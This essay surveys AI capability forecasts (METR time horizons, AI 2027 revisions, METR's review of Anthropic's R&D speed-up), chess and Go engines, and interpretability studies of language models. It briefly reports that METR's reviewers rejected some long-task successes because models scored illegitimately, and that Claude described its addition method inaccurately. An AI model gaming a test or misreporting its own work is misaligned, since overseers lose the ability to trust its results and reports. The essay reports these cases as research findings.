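METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Its progress report (METR, 2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model can do nearly all of them, its 50% point lies beyond most of the data, and a few results on the longest tasks can change it greatly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimate for the best public models of early 2026 as 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61. It also reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer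 than eight hours because the model had got its score illegitimately.

### From hours to a working year

Extending the line takes one formula. If the horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every D months, it reaches a target of T hours after

D × log₂(T / 12) months

A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours, and a working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings. The first two rows below give the dates, counting from February 2026. The other two rows start from Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, in spring 2026.

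| Target | Success rate | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 50% | May 2027 | spring 2028 |
| Working year | 50% | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Working month | 80% | early 2028 | summer 2029 |
| Working year | 80% | spring 2029 | autumn 2031 |

Although the choice of doubling time matters a great deal to anyone planning for 2028, it hardly affects a forecast for 2100. Even if each doubling took seven years instead of seven months, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in about 2077.

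Forecasters who saw this trend mostly did not extrapolate it. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its LEAP panel how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published the result for Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's median forecast and came within half an hour of the other two.

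The panel also estimated when a model would complete software tasks of eight hours or more with 80% success. The median estimates were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Starting from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the experts' date implies a doubling every year and a half to two years, far slower than any rate METR has measured. If the horizon keeps doubling every four to seven months, a model will reach eight hours by early 2027. METR may then struggle to confirm it, because a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours would probably have a 50% horizon well above 16 hours.

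### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit whose members include former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, uses such trends to forecast when AI will automate AI research. Most of that research is done on computers, and much of it is programming. If AI systems can do this research, they can speed up the development of their own successors, which is the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1965. Progress on software tasks could then lead to machines that surpass people at many other tasks.

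*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told this as a story. According to AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, AI in the story fully automates coding in early 2027, and the intelligence explosion follows late that year. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year. Their median, the year by which they gave even odds, was later because such AI might take decades but can't arrive before now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

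The group later built a model that estimates when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for code. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that the model originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective computation such an AI would need. The model then estimates when developers will have that much computation.

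Lifland and colleagues say that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether successive doublings get easier. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 4 / (1 − 0.9), or 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite. If every doubling takes four months, the horizon is only about a thousand times longer after 40 months. The data so far can't rule out either pattern.

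In August 2026 the group therefore added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method estimates how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. If programmers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the extra 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work five times as fast after 18 months. Uplift is closer to what the group wants to predict, but it is harder to measure than success on a test.

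Kokotajlo and his co-authors have changed their assessment of *AI 2027* twice. In January 2026, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying the Guardian, reported that they had moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034, and that Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. By August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", that AI's speedup of its own development was five months ahead of the scenario.

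### What METR found at Anthropic

The main cause of that revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave METR staff access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The staff reviewed scores for unreleased models, examined how much computation the company used and interviewed employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence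 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI assistance currently accounts for about 80% of it.

The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. The 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate their later growth. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

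Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

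The largest estimates came from informal polls, in which employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these quick answers as very weak evidence. Faster employees also don't speed up the whole company by the same amount, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain from output instead. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, from which he calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

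### The November forecasts

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds about 0.7.) Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

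| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the old model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

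All the authors now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Eli Lifland's earlier median estimate for the superhuman researcher was about 2030.

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems, because most of them extend the same burst of progress over the past year, much of it at one company. The last method also keeps only the model runs that match what happened, an outcome the model had given less than a 4% chance. This assumes that the model is right and an unlikely outcome occurred, but the model could instead be wrong. The authors also looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusions.

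Others moved in the same direction, though not always as far. The blogger thezvi thinks the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%, and that people who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier, based on evidence the companies had already published. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his personal views in three days of talks that month. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his estimate that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that systems "much better than humans at almost everything" will exist within a year.

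The economist and AI forecaster Ege Erdil is more cautious. In a conversation with Kokotajlo, which Patel (2026) introduces in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, so his forecast still makes human-level machines by 2100 more likely than not.

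### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that the graphs behind these forecasts are badly misleading. OpenAI and Google had begun to publish how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it, sorted by length. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

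Estimates of METR's horizon from the latest capability scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* projection is more than 100 times too long by this standard. Naam thinks the cause is how test tasks are selected. Automatic scoring requires a clear criterion of success, which excludes the messy work that fills most people's days.

A less worrying explanation for part of the gap is that METR's professionals start each task without background knowledge, like new employees. Someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. If staff at OpenAI and Google count the time an experienced colleague would need, adjusting for this could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Messiness and other differences would account for the rest.

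A fixed 33-fold gap would also only delay the forecasts, by about five doublings. That is 20 months if each doubling takes four months, and about three years if each takes seven. Naam recognises this, and his more important claim is that the gap is widening. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied. If the gap is widening, the real trend rises more slowly as well as starting later.

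Four months is a short period for estimating a slope, though. As AI improves, staff may also give it tasks that are harder but not longer, which would hide some of its progress. Naam's data are still the better guide to what AI can do unaided in a real workplace today. METR's data are better for comparing models over several years, because METR gives every model nearly the same test.

Naam also disputes what caused the speed-up at Anthropic. He attributes much of it to the company catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. METR's finding about training computation addresses only part of this argument, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

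METR accepts most of what critics say about its tasks. It says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, because its tasks are nearly all software, need no prior context and have clear answers, while most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. Its own studies found that models do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when reviewers judge the whole work instead of running automatic tests. METR defends its growth trend on the grounds that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the length of tasks AI can do differs greatly between fields.

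METR also defends its choice of an exponential curve. On data up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR rejects an S-curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowing. It adds that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to publish a ceiling, but it also means the trend can't rule one out.

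### From software to every skill

METR's trend supports the claim that machines will match all human skills only if the growth continues, but it can be far slower than it is now. Going from Naam's 16 minutes to a working year at 80% success takes about 13 doublings. With 74 years left until 2100, each doubling could take more than five years. The slower growth Naam describes would therefore weaken a forecast for 2027 far more than one for 2100, while a permanent ceiling at a few days or weeks of work would weaken both.

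The horizon also has to measure something that jobs require. METR counts only tasks that can't be split into independent pieces, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as one 1,000-hour task. A head teacher's year is partly one long task, since a decision in September affects what is possible in May. But a head teacher also has to know the staff and decide what the school should aim for, and no one can run a thousand trial years to score the results. A 2,000-hour horizon on software would not show that a model can do any of this.

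The growth also has to extend to other skills. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. If AI's horizon for some kind of work were a thousand times shorter than for software, it would be ten doublings behind, which is less than six years at seven months each. But this assumes that the other skill improves at a similar rate. Software is unusually favourable because a program can check the answer in seconds and a model can practise millions of times, which isn't possible when nursing frail patients. Physical skills also need better robots, and even the AI Futures Project's milestone of automating all white-collar work excludes them.

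Automated research could get round this problem. If AI systems became better than people at AI research, they might work out how to learn from fewer examples or control a robot's hand, so the software trend wouldn't have to extend directly to nursing. This is the strongest reason to think a software benchmark matters for other skills. The argument assumes that research judgement is enough, but progress in nursing or robotics may also need years of trials in hospitals and factories. Such delays could easily make a forecast for 2030 wrong, though there is time for many trials before 2100.

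People might also choose to stop developing AI. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the project wants one. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, and thezvi reports in *AI #197* that by December he had set out what legislation should include. Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, oppose a slowdown.

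A ten-year pause starting in 2027 would push a forecast date of 2030 back to 2040, and one of 2040 back to 2050. That would make most of the November forecasts wrong but barely affect the forecast for 2100. For a pause to make the 2100 forecast wrong, governments would have to maintain it for most of the century in every country able to train large models, while chips and published research made it steadily cheaper to break.

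## Chess and Go: superhuman play by other means

Chess and Go are the clearest examples of skills at which machines have already passed everyone. Such skills are a better guide than forecast dates to whether the machines that match people will have minds like ours. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and another program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Researchers have since studied how such programs choose their moves and where they go wrong.

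### Three ways to choose a chess move

A grandmaster quickly sees that only a few moves in a position deserve attention. He works out where each might lead and judges the resulting positions from experience. Nobody can count exactly how many positions he considers, but at one a second he would examine 180 in three minutes.

Deep Blue applied human knowledge of chess on a scale that no human could, examining about 200 million positions a second. Its designers built the formula that scored these positions by hand. They included factors that chess books recommend, such as king safety, and added others to correct known weaknesses of computers. Deep Blue then looked for the line of play that would give it the best score if its opponent also played well.

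AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, searched much less than conventional chess programs and started with no human knowledge except the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match against Stockfish, a champion conventional program. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

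| | Grandmaster | Deep Blue | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions per second | Very few | About 200 million | About 80,000 |
| How it judges a position | Experience and study | A formula written by its designers | A neural network |
| What it took from people | Books, coaches and other players' games | The factors in the formula | The rules |

Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's selective search arguably more "human-like", but that is true only by comparison with Stockfish. AlphaZero examined about 900 times fewer positions than Stockfish, but 80,000 times more than a person would at one a second.

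### Search guided by a neural network

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move looks. It also outputs a value that predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search uses these outputs in four steps.

1. From the position on the board, pick a move, favouring those that have scored well so far, that the network rates highly, or that the search has seldom tried.
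2. Pick the opponent's reply in the same way, and continue until the search reaches a position it hasn't seen before.
3. Run the network on the new position.
4. Add the resulting value to the running average of every move that led there, counting it as good or bad depending on whose move it was, and start again from the top.

After many rounds, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. In training, it moves after 800 rounds. The standard formula for picking a move in the first two steps is to take the one with the highest

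Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is how often the search has tried any move from that position, and c sets how much to explore.

AlphaZero learned by playing itself. Training adjusted the network so that its move probabilities came closer to the moves the search chose, and its predictions of the result closer to how the games ended. A better network improved the search, which then produced better moves for the network to learn from. With 5,000 specialised chips generating the games, AlphaZero was outplaying the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training.

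This loosely resembles how people play, since they also look ahead and judge the positions they reach. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* proposes that people new to a game run a scaled-down version of the same kind of computation. But the details differ, since no person plays out hundreds of lines before every move and averages the results.

### Move 37

Nobody could repeat Deep Blue's approach in Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the game is so subtle that no scientist found good rules of thumb for judging a position, and programs had to learn to judge one. Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, on thousands of games between experts, then had it play against versions of itself.

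On 10 March 2016, AlphaGo played its second game against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. On move 37, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where players would normally expect to give up too much territory. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's moves in this game surprised the expert commentators. AlphaGo won the game, and later the match. Lee said he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

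AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move, as the professional player Fan Hui explains on Google Arts & Culture. The board had about 325 empty points, so someone choosing among them at random would have been about thirty times more likely to pick that one. On this estimate, training steered expert players away from the move rather than merely failing to suggest it.

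AlphaGo could still find the move because its search does not rely only on the network's probabilities. Suppose the search has made 10,000 tries from a position, 9,000 of them on a favourite move with a probability of one half. The second term in the formula above is then about 0.006c for the favourite and 0.01c for an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If the two look equally good otherwise, the search will try the unlikely one, and keep returning to it if the results are good. Bailey reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome such a low probability.

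Kasparov had the opposite experience in 1997. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that Deep Blue's patient play in the second game astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly twenty years. How a move looks is a poor guide to the process that produced it. Deep Blue's play seemed suspiciously human even though it examined 200 million positions a second, while AlphaGo had studied thousands of human games and still made a move that hardly any human would.

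Training on human games also turned out to be unnecessary. AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely from self-play, beat an improved version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185, and no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

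People have since learned from the machines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human players have chosen the same moves as such programs much more often since 2017. *Computers and chess masters* cites a natural experiment suggesting that the programs improved human play. South Korean players who had no access to them during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. So people could learn a style of play that seemed alien in 2016, even if they could not have carried out the process that discovered it.

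### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

A program might search in an unfamiliar way and still judge positions much as people do. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tested this by looking for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls AlphaZero an ideal test because it never trained on human data and so could not have learned the concepts from people.

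The method is called probing. McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 human games and computed the value of each concept in each position, for example 1 if the player still had both bishops and 0 if not. They also recorded the network's activations, the 16,384 numbers that each of its main layers produces when it processes a position. Then they looked for a weighted sum of those numbers that would predict the concept:

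predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. The researchers kept the probe simple because a more powerful one might compute the concept on its own. They tested each probe on positions it hadn't seen, and repeated the process for every layer at many stages of training.

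They did this for 116 concepts of their own and for the parts of Stockfish's scoring formula. Many were hard to predict at first but became much easier after about 32,000 of the million training steps. In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues (2021) report that a probe accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Another could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search.

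Probes couldn't find some chess concepts in AlphaZero, especially ones about pawns, though the probes may have been too simple to detect them. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's assessment of the pieces each side had left became harder to predict from AlphaZero's later layers. AlphaZero's valuation of the pieces seems to have approached the conventional values and then moved away from them as its play improved.

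McGrath and colleagues point out that probes show only correlation, since a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Later researchers have therefore altered activations to see whether the chosen move changes. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses this technique on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero, and adds to earlier evidence that its network has learned to look ahead. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that the network's learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

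Even if AlphaZero uses these concepts, it may do so because chess requires them rather than because it thinks like a person. Any player who wants to win, for example, has to notice when the queen is in danger. The probing results are good evidence that AlphaZero isn't wholly alien, but weaker evidence that it has anything like a human mind.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern in the activations that was stronger in the preferred line at every step. They kept a pattern only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones and if examples of it helped another AI system learn to play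 such positions.

In one example, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack a weakened king, and most players would press on. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and eases the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four top grandmasters then tried to learn these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) gives the results as percentages, from which the numbers of puzzles can be calculated.

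| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one did so by only one puzzle, and the later puzzles may have been easier. There was also no comparison group. After studying a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster might do better simply by looking for surprising moves, without learning any particular concept. Still, some clearly followed the ideas, since grandmasters' comments on the later puzzles often mentioned AlphaZero's move before they played something else.

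The concepts mostly combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual human principles. This suggests that people can learn some of what is new to them in AlphaZero's play. The concepts don't show how much people couldn't learn, because the method selects for concepts that are simple to represent and easy to teach.

### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

The best evidence that these programs differ from people is that weak opponents can be trained to beat them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained solely to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), the adversaries won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateurs easily beat the adversaries.

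In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack can succeed even when KataGo examines up to ten million positions per move, so more search does not reliably prevent it. One of the researchers, an experienced Go player, learned the attack and used it without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs.

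Nobody has fully established why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups. One plausible explanation is that its network evaluates a group by passing information from each point to its neighbours. In a ring, that information can travel back to where it started, so the network may count the same escape routes twice. Self-play would seldom correct the mistake, because an opponent with the same flaw is unlikely to create the positions that expose it.

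KataGo's developer added positions from these attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this helped only partly. A new attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. KataGo then received further defensive training, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. Both versions are now more than two years old, and later ones may be harder to beat. But the new attacks used the same basic trick with differently shaped groups of stones inside the ring, and people handle all of those shapes easily.

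The contest was somewhat unfair to KataGo, because the attackers could practise against a fixed copy of it, which no one can do with a human champion. A professional who lost to the trick would also be on guard in the next game, whereas KataGo needs retraining. Still, the failure shows that KataGo's mastery of Go differs from a professional's in more than strength. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call this kind of mixture of superhuman skill and unexpected weakness "strange intelligence".

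### Why board games are a poor guide to other work

Superhuman skill at chess and Go did not require a human process, as the Susskinds' case against the "AI fallacy" implies. But the methods that succeeded there depend on features of these games that most work lacks.

AlphaZero can search ahead because the rules specify exactly what the board will look like after each move. No such rules exist for how a patient will respond to a drug, or a team to a new manager. A program could search using a model of the patient or the team, but it would tend to find plans that look good because of errors in the model.

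The rules of chess and Go also stay the same. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead, but falls close to amateur level at Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. Jobs can change more than this, as a manager's might when a competitor goes bankrupt.

Training also needs a clear result, which every game of chess provides. The lesson of AlphaZero applies best to other work that comes close to this, such as writing a formal proof that a computer can check. Results are less clear in medicine and management. A doctor can see whether a patient recovered, but not what would have happened under a different treatment, and a manager's good year may be due to the economy.

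Parenting is harder still, because parents disagree about what counts as doing it well, and the results take about twenty years to appear. A parent also has only a few children and can raise each of them just once, whereas AlphaZero trained on nearly three billion positions (700,000 batches of 4,096) and its mistakes harmed nobody.

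## What happens inside language models, and how human it is

AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, whereas language models learn from trillions of words, most of them written by people. Language models may therefore have picked up human ways of thinking, which would make their minds fairly human-like in process.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. Six and nine make 15, so they write the 5, carry the 1, and add it to the 3 and the 5 to get 9, which makes the answer 95. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, does the sum when it gives only the answer. The researchers work for Anthropic, which made the model.

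When Claude adds 36 and 59, it follows two paths at once. One estimates the sum by adding "something near 36" to "something near 60", and gets about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the sum again in that conversation and found the same two paths. Claude learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but people's writing doesn't show how to add in one's head, so Claude had to develop its own method during training.

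People also give false explanations like Claude's. In experiments on "choice blindness", people pick one of two photographs, are handed the other by sleight of hand, and often explain why they chose the one they were handed. Claude's method of adding is a better sign of a difference, though it partly resembles what people do. Many people know the one-digit sums by heart, as Claude does, and estimate a total before working it out.

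A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which many layers of artificial neurons then modify. Looking at single neurons explains little about how the model does a sum, because each neuron takes part in many unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable network to imitate most of what Claude's neurons do. This network has 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. For each prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer, and remove the weak links.

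The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers check it by altering features in Claude itself. The feature for "6 plus 9" also becomes active when Claude predicts the publication year of volume 36 of a certain journal, which requires adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that Claude uses the feature to add.

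But the method often fails. It gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from the successes. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Researchers have learned a good deal about how one small model from 2024 adds two numbers, but they know much less about how the strongest models of 2026 prove theorems.

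On other tasks, the same model works in ways that look more human. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated features for Texas and then features for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Given the symptoms of a pregnant patient, it activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous condition the prompt never named, and suggested asking about a symptom that would help confirm it. In about half the rhyming poems the researchers examined, it activated features for possible rhymes before it began the line. They had expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

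### Are better models more like brains?

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a broader approach in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, comparing 630 models with brain scans of four people who had looked at thousands of photographs. The 594 vision models processed the same photographs, and the 36 language models processed captions for them.

A brain and a model have no parts in common to compare directly, so Shen and colleagues compared patterns of similarity. Suppose three of the photographs show a dog, a wolf and a teapot. If the dog and the wolf produce similar brain activity and the teapot produces something quite different, one can ask whether the model's internal numbers follow the same pattern. Doing this for every pair of photographs gives one table of similarities for the model, K, and one for the brain, L. The alignment score, called centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

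CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

where HSIC measures how far two tables rise and fall together. The score works much like a correlation, with 1 for tables that match perfectly apart from their scale and 0 for tables with nothing in common.

Models that did better on standard tests also had higher alignment scores. Test performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in alignment among language models (a correlation of 0.89) and 28% among vision models (0.53). The figure for language models is less reliable than it looks, because many of the 36 come from the same few families.

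Shen and colleagues also followed two families of models through training. In the language models, alignment levelled off about a tenth of the way through, when scores on two tests were only about half their eventual maximum. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a "necessary stepping stone" to ability.

The timing is consistent with this but doesn't establish it. Early in training, a model probably learns to separate broad categories such as animals and kitchens, which would raise its alignment score whether or not later skills depended on it. Over the remaining nine-tenths of training, the models improved a great deal while their overall alignment hardly changed and alignment in their middle layers fell, so this measure captured little of what they learned then. The brain data also come from people looking passively at photographs, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge,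 so they contain little information about how people reason.

For vision, other measures give the opposite result. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) used models from the same public library as Shen and colleagues, but tested how well each model's activity predicted the firing of neurons in a part of the monkey brain that recognises objects. On an established benchmark, models that classified images more accurately also predicted the neurons better, up to about 70% accuracy on a standard set of images. Above that, more accurate models predicted the neurons less well. EVA-02, a 2023 model that classifies images better than people do, was no more brain-like than a small model from 2019.

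Linsley and colleagues also had people mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. As models became more accurate, they at first relied more on these parts, but the most accurate ones rely increasingly on other things, such as background texture or even a watermark. Training models to rely on the marked parts can reverse this, and it also made them better at predicting the monkey neurons' responses. Vision models can therefore work in a more human-like way, but developers who care only about accuracy have little reason to make them do so.

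The two results conflict less than they seem to. A model might recognise boats by the water around them and still treat two photographs of boats as more alike than a boat and a teapot. Grouping pictures as a person does would raise its score on the measure Shen and colleagues used, but looking at the wrong part of each picture would lower its score on the one Linsley and colleagues used. Some disagreement remains, because Shen and colleagues report that alignment keeps rising among the most accurate vision models. Researchers would have to apply both measures to the same models and brains to find out why.

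### Do models converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some train on pictures and others on text. If this "Platonic representation hypothesis" is right, people might well have arrived at the same model.

Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from comparing which items vision models and language models represent as similar. With 1,000 captioned photographs, for example, they would find the ten photographs that a vision model represents as most similar to a given one, and the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that photograph's caption. If three of those captions belonged to the ten photographs, the overlap was 30%, compared with about 1% by chance. They found that the average overlap grew as models became more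 capable.

Part of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wider or deeper networks get higher similarity scores even when there is no real similarity. To correct for this, the researchers pair each photograph with a random caption and measure how much similarity remains. After the correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure, including CKA, largely disappears. Different models still place the same items near each other, but the distances between those items don't match.

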